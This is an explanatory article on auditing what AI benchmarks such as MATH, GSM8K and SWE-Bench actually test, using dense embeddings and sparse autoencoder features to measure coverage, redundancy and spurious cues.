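# Using embeddings and sparse features to find out what AI benchmarks actually test

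## What a benchmark claims to test, and the tools for checking it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Researchers use an AI model's average score on the set to measure some ability, such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. Auditing a benchmark means examining what its questions require and whether that matches the ability its makers say it tests. Large benchmarks hold thousands of questions, too many for one person to read carefully, so an auditor uses a program to convert each question into a list of numbers and then looks for patterns in the lists.

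An item is one question or task with its reference answer or scoring rule. The construct, a term from psychological testing, is the ability or tendency that the benchmark's makers say it measures.

MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, is a good example because its makers stated their construct plainly. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, ignoring harmless differences of format (0.5 and 1/2 count as the same). The construct is "problem-solving ability", by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean analysing a problem, picking useful heuristics out of many and chaining them into an answer, as distinct from "plug-and-chug"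 calculation. The program checks only the final answer, so someone has to examine the problems to test whether they really call for heuristics.

### From item scores to one number

Write $m_i$ for a model's score on item $i$, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The benchmark score over $N$ items is the mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Now sort the items by topic, with $n_t$ items in topic $t$ and accuracy $A_t$ on them. The same score becomes

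$$S = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,A_t$$

so it depends on the mix of topics as well as on the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic items right and 30% of geometry items. On a test with 80 arithmetic and 20 geometry items it scores 78%. Reverse the mix and the same model scores 42%.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for auditing with an example from MATH, where a model scored 53.9% overall but its topic scores ranged from 27.0% in intermediate algebra to 74.3% in prealgebra. The figures come from *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) and are for a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The overall score is higher than the plain mean of the seven topic scores, 51.3%, presumably because the topics with more items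 tend to have higher scores.

Two systems with nearly the same average score can also differ on individual topics. Didolkar and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the worked examples that go into the prompt before each question. Choosing complicated examples gave 50.30% accuracy overall, and choosing examples from the same topic as the question gave 50.31%. But same-topic examples did 4.4 points better on precalculus and 2.9 points worse on algebra. Some of this may be chance, because the seven topics share 5,000 test items, or about 700 each on average. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 700 items is about 1.9 points, so chance cannot account for a spread of 47 points between topics.

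### Four questions for an auditor

A benchmark may leave out part of what it claims to test. Bohacek and colleagues found that compilation and computer security were among the least represented subjects in SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. SWE-Bench draws on twelve projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

Different benchmarks can contain nearly the same problem. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group at Alibaba that builds the Qwen models, compares two problems, attributing one to MATH and the other to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one, Candy has spools of thread in four shades, and the solver must find what percentage are blue (60 of 150, or 40%). In the other, Gina has ten pairs of socks, and the solver must find what percentage are red (2 of 10, or 20%). Only the objects and numbers differ. A model that can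 solve one problem can nearly always solve the other, so the second adds little for ranking models. Both problems also come close to the plug-and-chug calculation that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted MATH to go beyond, which an auditor would want to note when assessing what MATH tests.

If the people writing a multiple-choice test qualify every correct option carefully but write the wrong ones hastily, the correct option will usually be the longest. A model that always picks the longest option then beats chance without knowing the subject. Length here is a spurious cue, which is a property of the items that predicts the right answer but is not part of the construct.

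The exam questions in a benchmark are complete and have one answer, whereas people ask chatbots about their lives, request stories and bring half-finished code, often in badly worded messages. A high exam score may carry over to real use, but an auditor needs to know how much the two kinds of text differ before assuming that it does.

### Embeddings, activations and sparse autoencoders

A program can compare texts only after something has turned them into numbers. The most common tool is an embedding model, a neural network that takes in a piece of text and puts out a vector, meaning an ordered list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the network until texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

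$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors here are dense embeddings, in which nearly every number is non-zero and no single number has a readable meaning. An auditor can learn that two items have a similarity of 0.83 and still not know whether they share a topic, a sentence pattern or a method of solution.

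Activations are the internal numbers of a language model. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. An activation reflects the context as well as the word, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Activations are still as hard to read as dense embeddings, because models appear to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in a vector, and so to spread each concept over many numbers.

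A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rebuilds the activation from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few in use at a time. Take an activation $x$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form (with $h$ where $a$ stands here):

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

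$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training sets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $a$ has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features plus a constant. Training minimises

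$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises total feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

A small example shows the effect of the second term. Let $x = (3, 4)$ and let the dictionary contain the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Three units of the first direction plus four of the second reconstruct $x$ exactly, as do five units of the third. The activity penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the third direction alone, so training favours the reconstruction with one active feature.

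Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit on how many features can be active. Those in Qwen-Scope keep only the 50 or 100 largest values for each token and set the rest to zero. The one for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, 16 times the length of the activation. Neither method directly rewards readable features. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better scores on sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Auditors therefore have reason to check the features before relying on them.

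### One item, from text to features

In one invented item, the question is "A shop has 12 red pens and 28 black pens. What percent of the pens are red?" and the reference answer is 30.

The auditor feeds the text to a reader model, a language model whose only job is to supply activations and which need not be the model under test. At the chosen layer each of the item's twenty or so tokens yields an activation. The encoder turns every activation into a list of feature values, nearly all zero. To get one list for the whole item, the auditor can keep each feature's highest value over all the tokens, which is how Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, proceed. With made-up labels and values, the result might begin like this:

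| Feature label | Token where it peaks | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages and proportions | "percent" | 6.1 |
| Counts of objects in word problems | "28" | 4.4 |
| Colours | "red" | 3.8 |
| Stationery and office supplies | "pens" | 2.9 |
| Questions asking for a number | "?" | 2.2 |

A real list would be far longer. With 50 features allowed per token, twenty tokens can bring out as many as 1,000, including features for such things as the start of a document. Qwen-Scope writes the set of active features of an item $x$ as

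$$F(x) = \{\,j : z_j(x) > 0\,\}$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$. There it comes from the item's last token alone, and this choice, like the choice of layer, changes what the list contains.

The question about Gina's socks would probably share four of the five features in the table, with clothing in place of stationery. This overlap shows that the two questions repeat each other despite their different wording. But one of the shared features is colours, which have nothing to do with percentages, so a count of shared features means little until someone has checked which features they are. The features also describe only the text of a question. Bohacek and colleagues warn that an active feature is not evidence that a model is competent at what the feature represents; competence shows only in the item scores.

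### Where the labels come from

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask for a label that fits the ones that do. The label then stays fixed for that SAE. Karvonen and colleagues describe a way to grade such labels, in which a language model predicts from the label alone which of a set of new passages will activate the feature. The grade is the accuracy of those predictions.

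Labels can mislead even when they look sensible. Bohacek and colleagues found a feature labelled as image contrast adjustment in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model from Meta, but it was activated by metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Another fault is feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE trained to use few features may learn one feature for pigs and another for every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words and fails on an arbitrary 5%. In an audit, absorption can make content look missing, so a test full of questions about pigs would seem to have none about mammals.

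Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the SAE they used, which the interpretability company Goodfire made for Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest the other labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, this SAE is a poor choice for auditing a safety benchmark.

### Topic labels and embedding clusters

Before SAE features, auditors described benchmarks with topic labels. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each MATH problem one of seven subjects, such as geometry or number theory, and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Makers of new datasets still use topic labels. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, has a taxonomy of 11 domains, 28 subjects and 11,611 tags.

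It is hard to decide how specific skill labels should be. When Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 name the skill behind each of MATH's 7,500 training problems, it produced about 5,000 names, many so specific that they would hardly apply to a second problem. Merging similar skills reduced these to 117. The merged labels carried information that MATH's seven subject labels lack, since GPT-4 scored 53.9% when prompted with worked examples of the same skill and 50.3% with examples of the same subject. But each problem got only one label, which did not cover its wording, its format or how its solution proceeds.

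Clustering embeddings avoids the need to label every text by hand. The common algorithm, K-means, starts with K centre points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until little changes. A person then reads examples from each cluster and names it. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like tone in chatbot responses, sorted real user prompts from the LMSYS collection into ten clusters this way, including life advice, coding, pop culture and math questions. The analyst chose the number ten in advance. Ten clusters give an adequate picture of what people ask about, but they don't show which kinds of math questions people ask, because all of those are in one cluster.

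Dense embeddings also tend to sort texts by subject matter even when the auditor cares about something else. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, dense embeddings grouped them by whether the problem was about time and distance, money, or counting objects. An embedding model explicitly instructed to group by reasoning style produced much the same groups. SAE features gave the researchers control over the basis of the grouping. When they kept only the 500 features whose labels came closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters separated solutions with steps marked by "First" and "Then", solutions with reasoning linked by "so" and "since", and solutions that calculated straight through. However, a language model that saw only the cluster descriptions assigned just 55% to 75% of the solutions to the correct SAE cluster, compared with over 90% for two of the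 three dense clusters.

*Less is Enough* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It proves that dense clusters only approximate the coverage of task-relevant features, while SAE features capture it exactly. But the paper defines coverage in terms of SAE features, so the result is close to true by definition and cannot show that those features are the right units for describing a test.

Bohacek and colleagues prefer SAE features to a general text embedding because separate features are easier to interpret and because features from the model under test reflect what that model represents. The second reason doesn't apply when the features come from a different model, as they do for Jiang and colleagues, who study texts and need only one reader model for all of them. Jiang and colleagues also note that SAE features are not built to measure similarity and that clustering with them takes more computation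 than with dense embeddings, so an auditor who only wants to find near-duplicates may do better with dense embeddings.

### The order of work

An audit starts by representing every item as a vector, dense or sparse. The auditor then profiles the benchmark by recording how often and how strongly each feature appears across its items. A profile means little alone, so the auditor compares it with what the construct ought to include, another benchmark, deployment traffic (the prompts and conversations a model receives in real use), or a model's item scores. The auditor must verify any suspicions this raises by reading the items behind each number and repeating the analysis with another SAE or a different sample. After these checks, the auditor can act on a finding by writing new items, cutting repeated ones, rewording those that give the answer away, or reporting scores separately for the parts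 of the test that behave differently.

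## Turning each test item into a vector

Before any analysis, an auditor has to turn the text of each item into a vector, using an embedding model or an SAE. With an SAE, the auditor also has to decide which model and layer to take activations from, whether to include the answer with the question, how to combine values across tokens, and how strong a feature must be to count as active.

Three published set-ups differ on most of these points. Bohacek and colleagues apply their method, Competency Gaps, to five open models, and the table shows the main one.

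| | Bohacek and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplies activations | The model under test, Llama 3.1 8B | One reader model, Llama 3.3 70B | A Qwen model |
| Layer | 19 | 50 | Any layer |
| Value of a feature for an item | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Value at the last token |

### Embedding model or SAE

With an embedding model, the auditor has little to decide, because the developer has already chosen how to turn tokens into one vector. The auditor therefore gives up control over which properties of the text matter. Jiang and colleagues measured how much that control helps in clustering and search.

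For clustering, they reduced each SAE vector to the set of features active in the text. They compared two texts, with feature sets $A$ and $B$, by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either text:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the questions about pens and socks each have five active features and share four, six features are active in at least one question, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as links between texts and looks for groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

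The researchers tried this on 960 news paragraphs written by a language model, which varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. To sort by style, for example, they had a language model suggest key phrases and kept the 100 features whose labels were closest to each phrase. The reduced SAE vectors separated the paragraphs by each of the four properties. Dense embeddings and an embedding model that accepts instructions both grouped the paragraphs by topic, whichever property the researchers wanted.

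Real text was harder to sort. Jiang and colleagues tried to sort IMDb film descriptions by how they portray the characters, then asked a language model to place each description in one of five groups using only the group labels. The model chose the right group for 34% to 87% of descriptions when the groups came from the instructed embedding, and for 17% to 71% when they came from the SAE. Guessing would give about 20%. The embedding's groups were easier to recognise, but they were mostly genres, such as war films and crime thrillers, rather than the types of character portrayal the researchers had asked for.

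For the GSM8K solutions, they also measured how tightly each group clustered in the dense embedding space. The dense groups were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random sets of texts, while the SAE's reasoning-style groups were only 2 to 4 tighter. This is probably partly because dense vectors barely capture the grouping the SAE found, and partly because the groups themselves are loose, given how often the language model misassigned solutions to them.

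Neither kind of vector recovered the known sentiment and emotion labels in two collections of Twitter posts. Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason is that if an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. The same problem affects any count of features in a benchmark, since subjects with more features in the SAE get more weight.

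#### Searching for items by a property

An auditor often wants to find every item with some property, such as questions that mix two languages. Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of search on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 property descriptions per collection. A language model judged which texts fitted each description. In the SAE search, an embedding model finds features whose labels resemble the description, and a language model ranks them and discards irrelevant ones. Each text's score is a weighted sum of its values on the remaining features. The strongest dense-embedding method they compared it with used a language model to write example phrases, then searched for texts with similar embeddings.

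The measure is average precision. Let $R$ be the set of texts that fit the description, $r_k$ be 1 if the text at rank $k$ fits and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ be the share of fitting texts among the top $k$:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(k)\,r_k$$

If two texts fit a description and the search ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The table gives the mean over all descriptions.

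| Texts searched | Dense embedding with example phrases | SAE | Both rankings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web, book and code text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

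The SAE did better on responses, reasoning traces and stories, about equally well on the Pile and biology abstracts, and worse on prompts. Prompts are the texts most like benchmark items, so an SAE won't necessarily search a test better than an embedding model. Combining the two rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces.

The two methods differed far more on individual searches than on average. With each at its best settings, the SAE search scored 0.810 and the dense search 0.235 at finding prompts that mix languages. For prompts with emojis, they scored 0.480 and 0.066. The dense search did better at finding requests to tell a story, scoring 0.719 against 0.110. The SAE feature closest to that query covered creative writing in general, which may have brought in poems and other requests. The SAE search also did worse at finding philosophical questions, scoring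 0.114 against 0.577, even though its top feature had almost exactly that label.

Dense embeddings tend to find texts about a property, while SAE features can find texts that have it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for responses stuck in a loop, the dense embedding returned remarks about models and their memory, while the SAE returned responses that kept repeating the same phrase. SAE features are therefore better for style, format and other properties an item has but doesn't mention. For subject matter, dense embeddings are at least as good and simpler to use.

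#### SAEs trained on text embeddings

Researchers can combine the two approaches by training the SAE on dense embeddings instead of a language model's activations. The embedding model produces one vector per text, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a layer or combine activations across tokens, and the SAE splits that vector into features that researchers can label. Jiang and colleagues cite two uses of such SAEs. Charles O'Neill and colleagues and Hao Kang and colleagues used them to control retrieval, and Rajiv Movva and colleagues used them to suggest which properties of a text predict a label.

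An SAE trained on embeddings can only recover what the embedding retains. On 10,000 chatbot responses, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a dense embedding whether each feature of their activation-based SAE would be active. Among features of similar frequency, religious ceremonies were among the easiest to predict and command-line arguments among the hardest. Very specific and very generic features seem to be the hardest to predict, though they find it difficult to say exactly which features are predictable. This is a reason to prefer activations when auditing a coding benchmark, where command-line arguments matter. Their baselines did not include an embedding-based SAE, so we don't know how much would be lost in a real search.

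#### Coverage counted in SAE features

According to *Less is Enough*, SAE features preserve what matters for a task better than clusters of dense embeddings do. The paper counts coverage in SAE features, so a comparison by that measure favours them from the start. Take a large reference collection $P$ that represents the task and a smaller collection $Q$ whose coverage is in question. A language model picks out the features relevant to the task. $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$ are the relevant features that rise above a threshold $\delta$ in at least one text of each collection, and

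$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}$$

Suppose the reference collection activates SAE features for percentages, ratios, fractions and averages, and a small test activates only the first three. Its feature coverage is 3/4. If clustering the dense embeddings puts percentages and ratios in one cluster and fractions and averages in another, the test has items in both, so its cluster coverage is 2/2 even though no item activates the averages feature. An auditor who had defined coverage by clusters would consider 2/2 correct and 3/4 wrong. Neither calculation settles whether a mathematics test needs questions on averages. The 3/4 also depends on the SAE, the threshold and which features a language model chose as relevant.

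The main argument for working with features in *Less is Enough* is a bound on how far apart two collections can be:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{cond}}\right)}$$

The left side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the sources' feature values $Z$ differ, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{cond}}$ is the difference that the features miss, between texts that have the same feature values. The same derivation works for any other way of turning a text into numbers, including a dense embedding, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{cond}}$ is zero if the embedding gives every text its own vector. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer SAE features.

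A better argument is the practical result in *Less is Enough*, which reports that SAE features guide the writing of new training data better than dense clusters do. This is evidence that the features are useful for training, but not necessarily for testing.

### The tested model's activations or a reader model's

For Bohacek and colleagues, a gap in a benchmark is a concept that the tested model represents internally but the benchmark fails to bring out. The tested model's own SAE is therefore the natural choice for them, even though the results then depend on that SAE.

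Jiang and colleagues use a single reader model, which can process text from any source, including responses from commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot obtain. They could also compare responses from ten models directly, because the reader model gives every text the same list of features, whereas each model's own SAE would have a different list.

Bohacek and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and SAE matters by repeating their analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with the activations and SAE of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model. The score distributions had similar shapes and medians, and the best and worst concepts fell under similar themes. Individual features differed. For example, a Llama feature for explaining time requirements and duration corresponded to a broader Gemma feature for dates and number sequences. Llama's SAE dictionary was 2.8 times as large as Gemma's. They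 conclude that researchers can use another model's SAE to analyze a model that lacks one, though they expect a model-specific SAE with a larger dictionary to be more precise.

The result also weakens their case for using the tested model's own SAE. If another model's features lead to the same themes, most of what the audit finds probably comes from the benchmark's text and would appear with any competent model. The two models may also represent text similarly because they learned from similar data, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Agreement on themes is also weak support for a claim about one particular missing feature.

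As Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, the tested model's own SAE also cannot show that a benchmark omits a concept the model does not represent at all. This matters most for weak models. If a small model has no representation of tax law, for example, its SAE will not list tax law among the things the benchmark omits. A stronger reader model reduces the problem but does not remove it, because its SAE also has a limited dictionary.

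So the tested model's own SAE suits questions about that one model, such as which of its internal concepts a safety test doesn't cover. A reader model is better for comparing models and for questions about the items, such as whether two tests duplicate each other.

#### How large a reader model to use

Jiang and colleagues compared their 70B reader with Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that, to their knowledge, had the same design, dictionary size and training data. For 100 common features in each text collection, they wrote new labels from a few examples and had a language model judge which texts fitted each label. They computed an F1 score, which combines the share of activations that were correct with the share of fitting texts that activated the feature. The 70B reader scored clearly higher on chatbot responses from GPT-5, but the two scored about the same on the Pile and on biology abstracts.

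Both SAEs were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, so the larger reader helped only on similar text. For a benchmark of exam questions, the 8B reader may do nearly as well with much less compute. The search results also favoured chat-like text, which suggests that an auditor should check an SAE's training data before considering the reader's size.

### Which layer to use

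In most audits, someone else has already chosen the layer by training an SAE on it. Goodfire chose layer 19 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B, both about three-fifths of the way through. Bohacek and colleagues note that deeper layers tend to represent more abstract properties of sentences and passages, while earlier layers stay closer to the words. They picked layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as comparable, but that model has only 26 layers, so layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through. Some of the mismatch between the two models' features could come from this difference in depth.

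*Qwen-Scope* provides an SAE for every layer of seven models, which makes it possible to compare layers. The Qwen team did this for toxic language. They looked for features that fire more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, and classified a new text as toxic if any of a few selected features fired. In English, this gave F1 scores above 0.90 for both models they tried, and the best layers were in a narrow band in the middle-to-late part of the model. The features for toxic text in different languages overlapped most in the middle layers.

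An auditor who needs one layer can reasonably start slightly past the middle, and should try earlier layers if the benchmark covers several languages. But the evidence concerns toxicity, and the best layer for detecting other features, such as a proof technique, may be different. Bohacek and colleagues leave a systematic test of layer choice to future work.

### Question only, or question and answer

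Bohacek and colleagues compute their features from the input tokens alone, so the vector describes the question. In a chat model, though, such features can also reflect the response the model is about to give. One of their features is labeled "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and presumably fires on a request before the model has written a refusal.

Some properties of an item appear only in its answer. The question about red pens never mentions division, but a worked solution does. Jiang and colleagues clustered GSM8K's written solutions because reasoning style is a property of the solution. An auditor who wants to know what skills an item calls for should also make a vector from the reference solution, if there is one, and store it separately so that its features don't mix with the question's.

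A tested model's responses are less suitable for describing an item, because they also reflect the model's habits. When Jiang and colleagues compared ten models on the same prompts, Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which had the next highest rate.

For multiple-choice items, the auditor also has to encode the correct and incorrect options separately to look for cues that give away the answer, because a single vector for the whole item doesn't show which option a feature came from.

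### Combining the tokens

Write $a_{t,j}$ for the value of feature $j$ at token $t$ of an item with $T$ tokens. The three set-ups reduce these values to one number per feature as follows:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,j} \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_t a_{t,j} \qquad \text{last token: } a_{T,j}$$

Suppose an item has 100 tokens. Feature A activates at strength 10 on one token in the middle and not at all on the others. Feature B activates at strength 0.5 on every token.

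| | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A (one strong token) | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Feature B (weak throughout) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B's mean activation is five times A's, but A's maximum activation is twenty times B's. A is absent at the last token.

Bohacek and colleagues use the mean so that long items do not dominate the totals. The mean suits questions about emphasis, such as how much of a benchmark's text concerns geometry, but it dilutes features that activate on only a few tokens. If the auditor adds 100 tokens of standard instructions on which A does not activate, A's mean falls from 0.1 to 0.05, although the question is the same. It is therefore best to remove instructions common to all items before averaging.

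The maximum suits questions about whether a concept or giveaway word appears in any item, because a single word is enough to register. Its drawback is that longer items tend to activate more features, since every additional token is another chance for a feature to fire. At 50 features per token, a 1,000-token item could in principle activate most of a 65,536-feature dictionary. An auditor who compares a benchmark of long items with one of short items should match their lengths first.

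The Qwen team found extremely large activations, most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and removed them from the SAE's training data. An auditor who takes the maximum over tokens should probably leave out the first token, because one unreliable value there can set the maximum for the whole item.

The last token is the only one whose activation can depend on the entire item, because these models process text from left to right. *Qwen-Scope* uses this activation to measure redundancy between items. Each item then has at most 50 or 100 features whatever its length, which helps when counting how many new features each item adds. But those features may miss content from the middle of the item. If every item ends with the same instruction, they may also describe the instruction as much as the question. To detect toxicity, which can depend on a single word, *Qwen-Scope* takes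 the maximum over tokens instead.

Some items are also too long to process at once. The API that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so they analysed only shorter texts, but many software tasks are longer. If the vector records each feature's maximum, an auditor can split a long item into pieces and take the maximum over all of them, though tokens in later pieces lose the context of earlier ones. Using only the last token of the final piece would ignore all the earlier pieces.

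### When a feature counts as active

Many audit measures use only whether a feature is present. *Qwen-Scope* counts a feature as present if its value is above zero, so a feature that barely makes the top 50 or 100 gets the same weight as the strongest one.

Jiang and colleagues give two slightly different rules for when a feature counts as present in a text. In the main text of their paper, it must fire on more than one token, and in an appendix, on at least one. Feature A in the example fires on a single token, so it is absent under the first rule and present under the second. Requiring two tokens removes some accidental activations, but it can also remove a real one-word cue.

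With a threshold of zero, the same features are present whether you use the mean or the maximum, because an average of non-negative values is above zero exactly when at least one of them is. At higher thresholds, the results can differ. At 0.2, both features in the example are present if you use the maximum, but only B is present if you use the mean.

Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's activation strength over the benchmark suite, with no threshold for single items, and call a feature missing if the average falls below a small cut-off. A feature can therefore count as missing even if it fired weakly on a few items, so the auditor should search for those items before reporting that a subject is absent.

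### Computing cost

A dense embedding takes one pass of the text through an embedding model. Clustering and searching take more compute with SAE vectors than with dense ones, but Jiang and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

Running an SAE on the tested model adds little computation if the model is going to process the items anyway. Bohacek and colleagues put this at about one additional matrix multiplication at one layer. An audit needs only the SAE's encoder, which for Qwen3-8B multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 65,536 columns. That takes about 270 million multiplications per token. The model has about 8 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication for each, so the SAE adds about 3%. Running the encoders for all 36 layers would take about 9.7 billion multiplications per token, more than the model itself, so it makes sense to test several layers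 on a small sample first.

A separate reader model adds a full pass over every text, which for a 70B model takes more compute than any other step. But the vectors can be reused. To compare the responses of many models, Jiang and colleagues used 3.5 million tokens with the SAE, including 2.4 million for the reader, and 25 to 28 million with methods that had a language model compare the responses directly. For a single pair of models, the SAE used 0.7 million tokens, and the other methods used 1.3 to 1.7 million. The difference is larger with many models because the SAE method processes each response once, while the other methods process it again for every comparison.

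## Finding content a benchmark leaves out

With a vector for every item, an auditor can add up each feature's values across items and see which features a benchmark rarely activates. Competency Gaps, Bohacek and colleagues' method, turns this sum into a coverage score. They define a benchmark gap as content that a test should contain but doesn't. An auditor can also use the vectors to break down a model's scores by feature, but finding benchmark gaps doesn't require those scores.

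### How the coverage score works

The calculation starts with $\bar a_{i,j}$, the average value of feature $j$ over the tokens of item $i$.

The auditor adds up these averages over all the items in benchmark $b$ and divides the sum by the sum for the average feature. With $K$ features in the dictionary, the coverage of feature $j$ is

$$C_{b,j} = \frac{s_{b,j}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{b,k}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad s_{b,j} = \sum_{i \in b} \bar a_{i,j}$$

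Suppose the dictionary has four features, A to D, and their summed activations on a small test are 8, 2, 2 and 0. Dividing each sum by the average, 3, gives coverage scores of 2.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. Feature A gets 2.67 times as much activation as the average feature, and nothing in the test activates D.

A feature's coverage for a suite of benchmarks is the mean of its scores on each benchmark, so a benchmark with 300 items counts as much as one with 10,000. The table adds a second small test to the example.

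| Feature | Sum, test 1 | Coverage, test 1 | Sum, test 2 | Coverage, test 2 | Coverage, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.83 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each test misses at least one feature, but the two together miss none.

Bohacek and colleagues count features below a cut-off close to zero as missing, the lowest tenth of the rest as underrepresented, and those at the top of the ranking as overrepresented. The cut-off for missing features is fixed, so a suite's makers can eliminate missing features by adding items. Adding items can't eliminate underrepresented features, because the rule always picks a tenth of the remaining features, or roughly 4,500 with the Llama dictionary. If the makers wrote new items for all of them, a recount would again find about 4,500. The label is useful for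 deciding which features to look at first, but the number of underrepresented features doesn't measure how good a suite is.

A feature's coverage can also fall while every question that activates it remains in the benchmark. Suppose new items in test 1 raise feature A's sum from 8 to 20. The average sum rises from 3 to 6, and the coverage of B and C drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Coverage also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Four extra features that never activate would halve the original average from 3 to 1.5 and double every non-zero score, so coverage scores from two different SAEs are not on the same scale.

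Some features also have larger values than others whenever they activate, so a few items can make such a feature look well covered. Dividing each feature's sum by its usual level in a large mixed collection of text, instead of by the average feature's sum, would correct for this.

### What the ten-benchmark study found

The main study covers ten benchmarks and uses Llama 3.1 8B with the SAE that Goodfire trained for it. Besides GSM8K and MATH, the suite includes Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and Vectara, which tests whether a model can summarise a document without adding anything false. AGI Eval consists of exam questions written for people, and Social IQA has questions about everyday social situations. LogicBench tests logical inference, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a sentence refers to. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias.

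Coverage was very uneven. Scores are defined so that their average is 1, but most features scored well below that and a few scored far above it.

Only 314 features were not activated by any benchmark in the suite. The full dictionary has about 65,536 features, but the study seems to have used 45,199 of them, presumably those with usable labels, which would make the missing share 0.7%. Individually, every benchmark except Vectara left at least 30% of the features inactive.

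The best-covered features included those for the start of a new conversation or topic, step-by-step mathematical explanations, and discussions of English Premier League football. Bohacek and colleagues attribute the coverage of football and new conversations to accidents in how the benchmarks' makers collected their data. They also found that the benchmarks heavily covered features for authority, control and following instructions.

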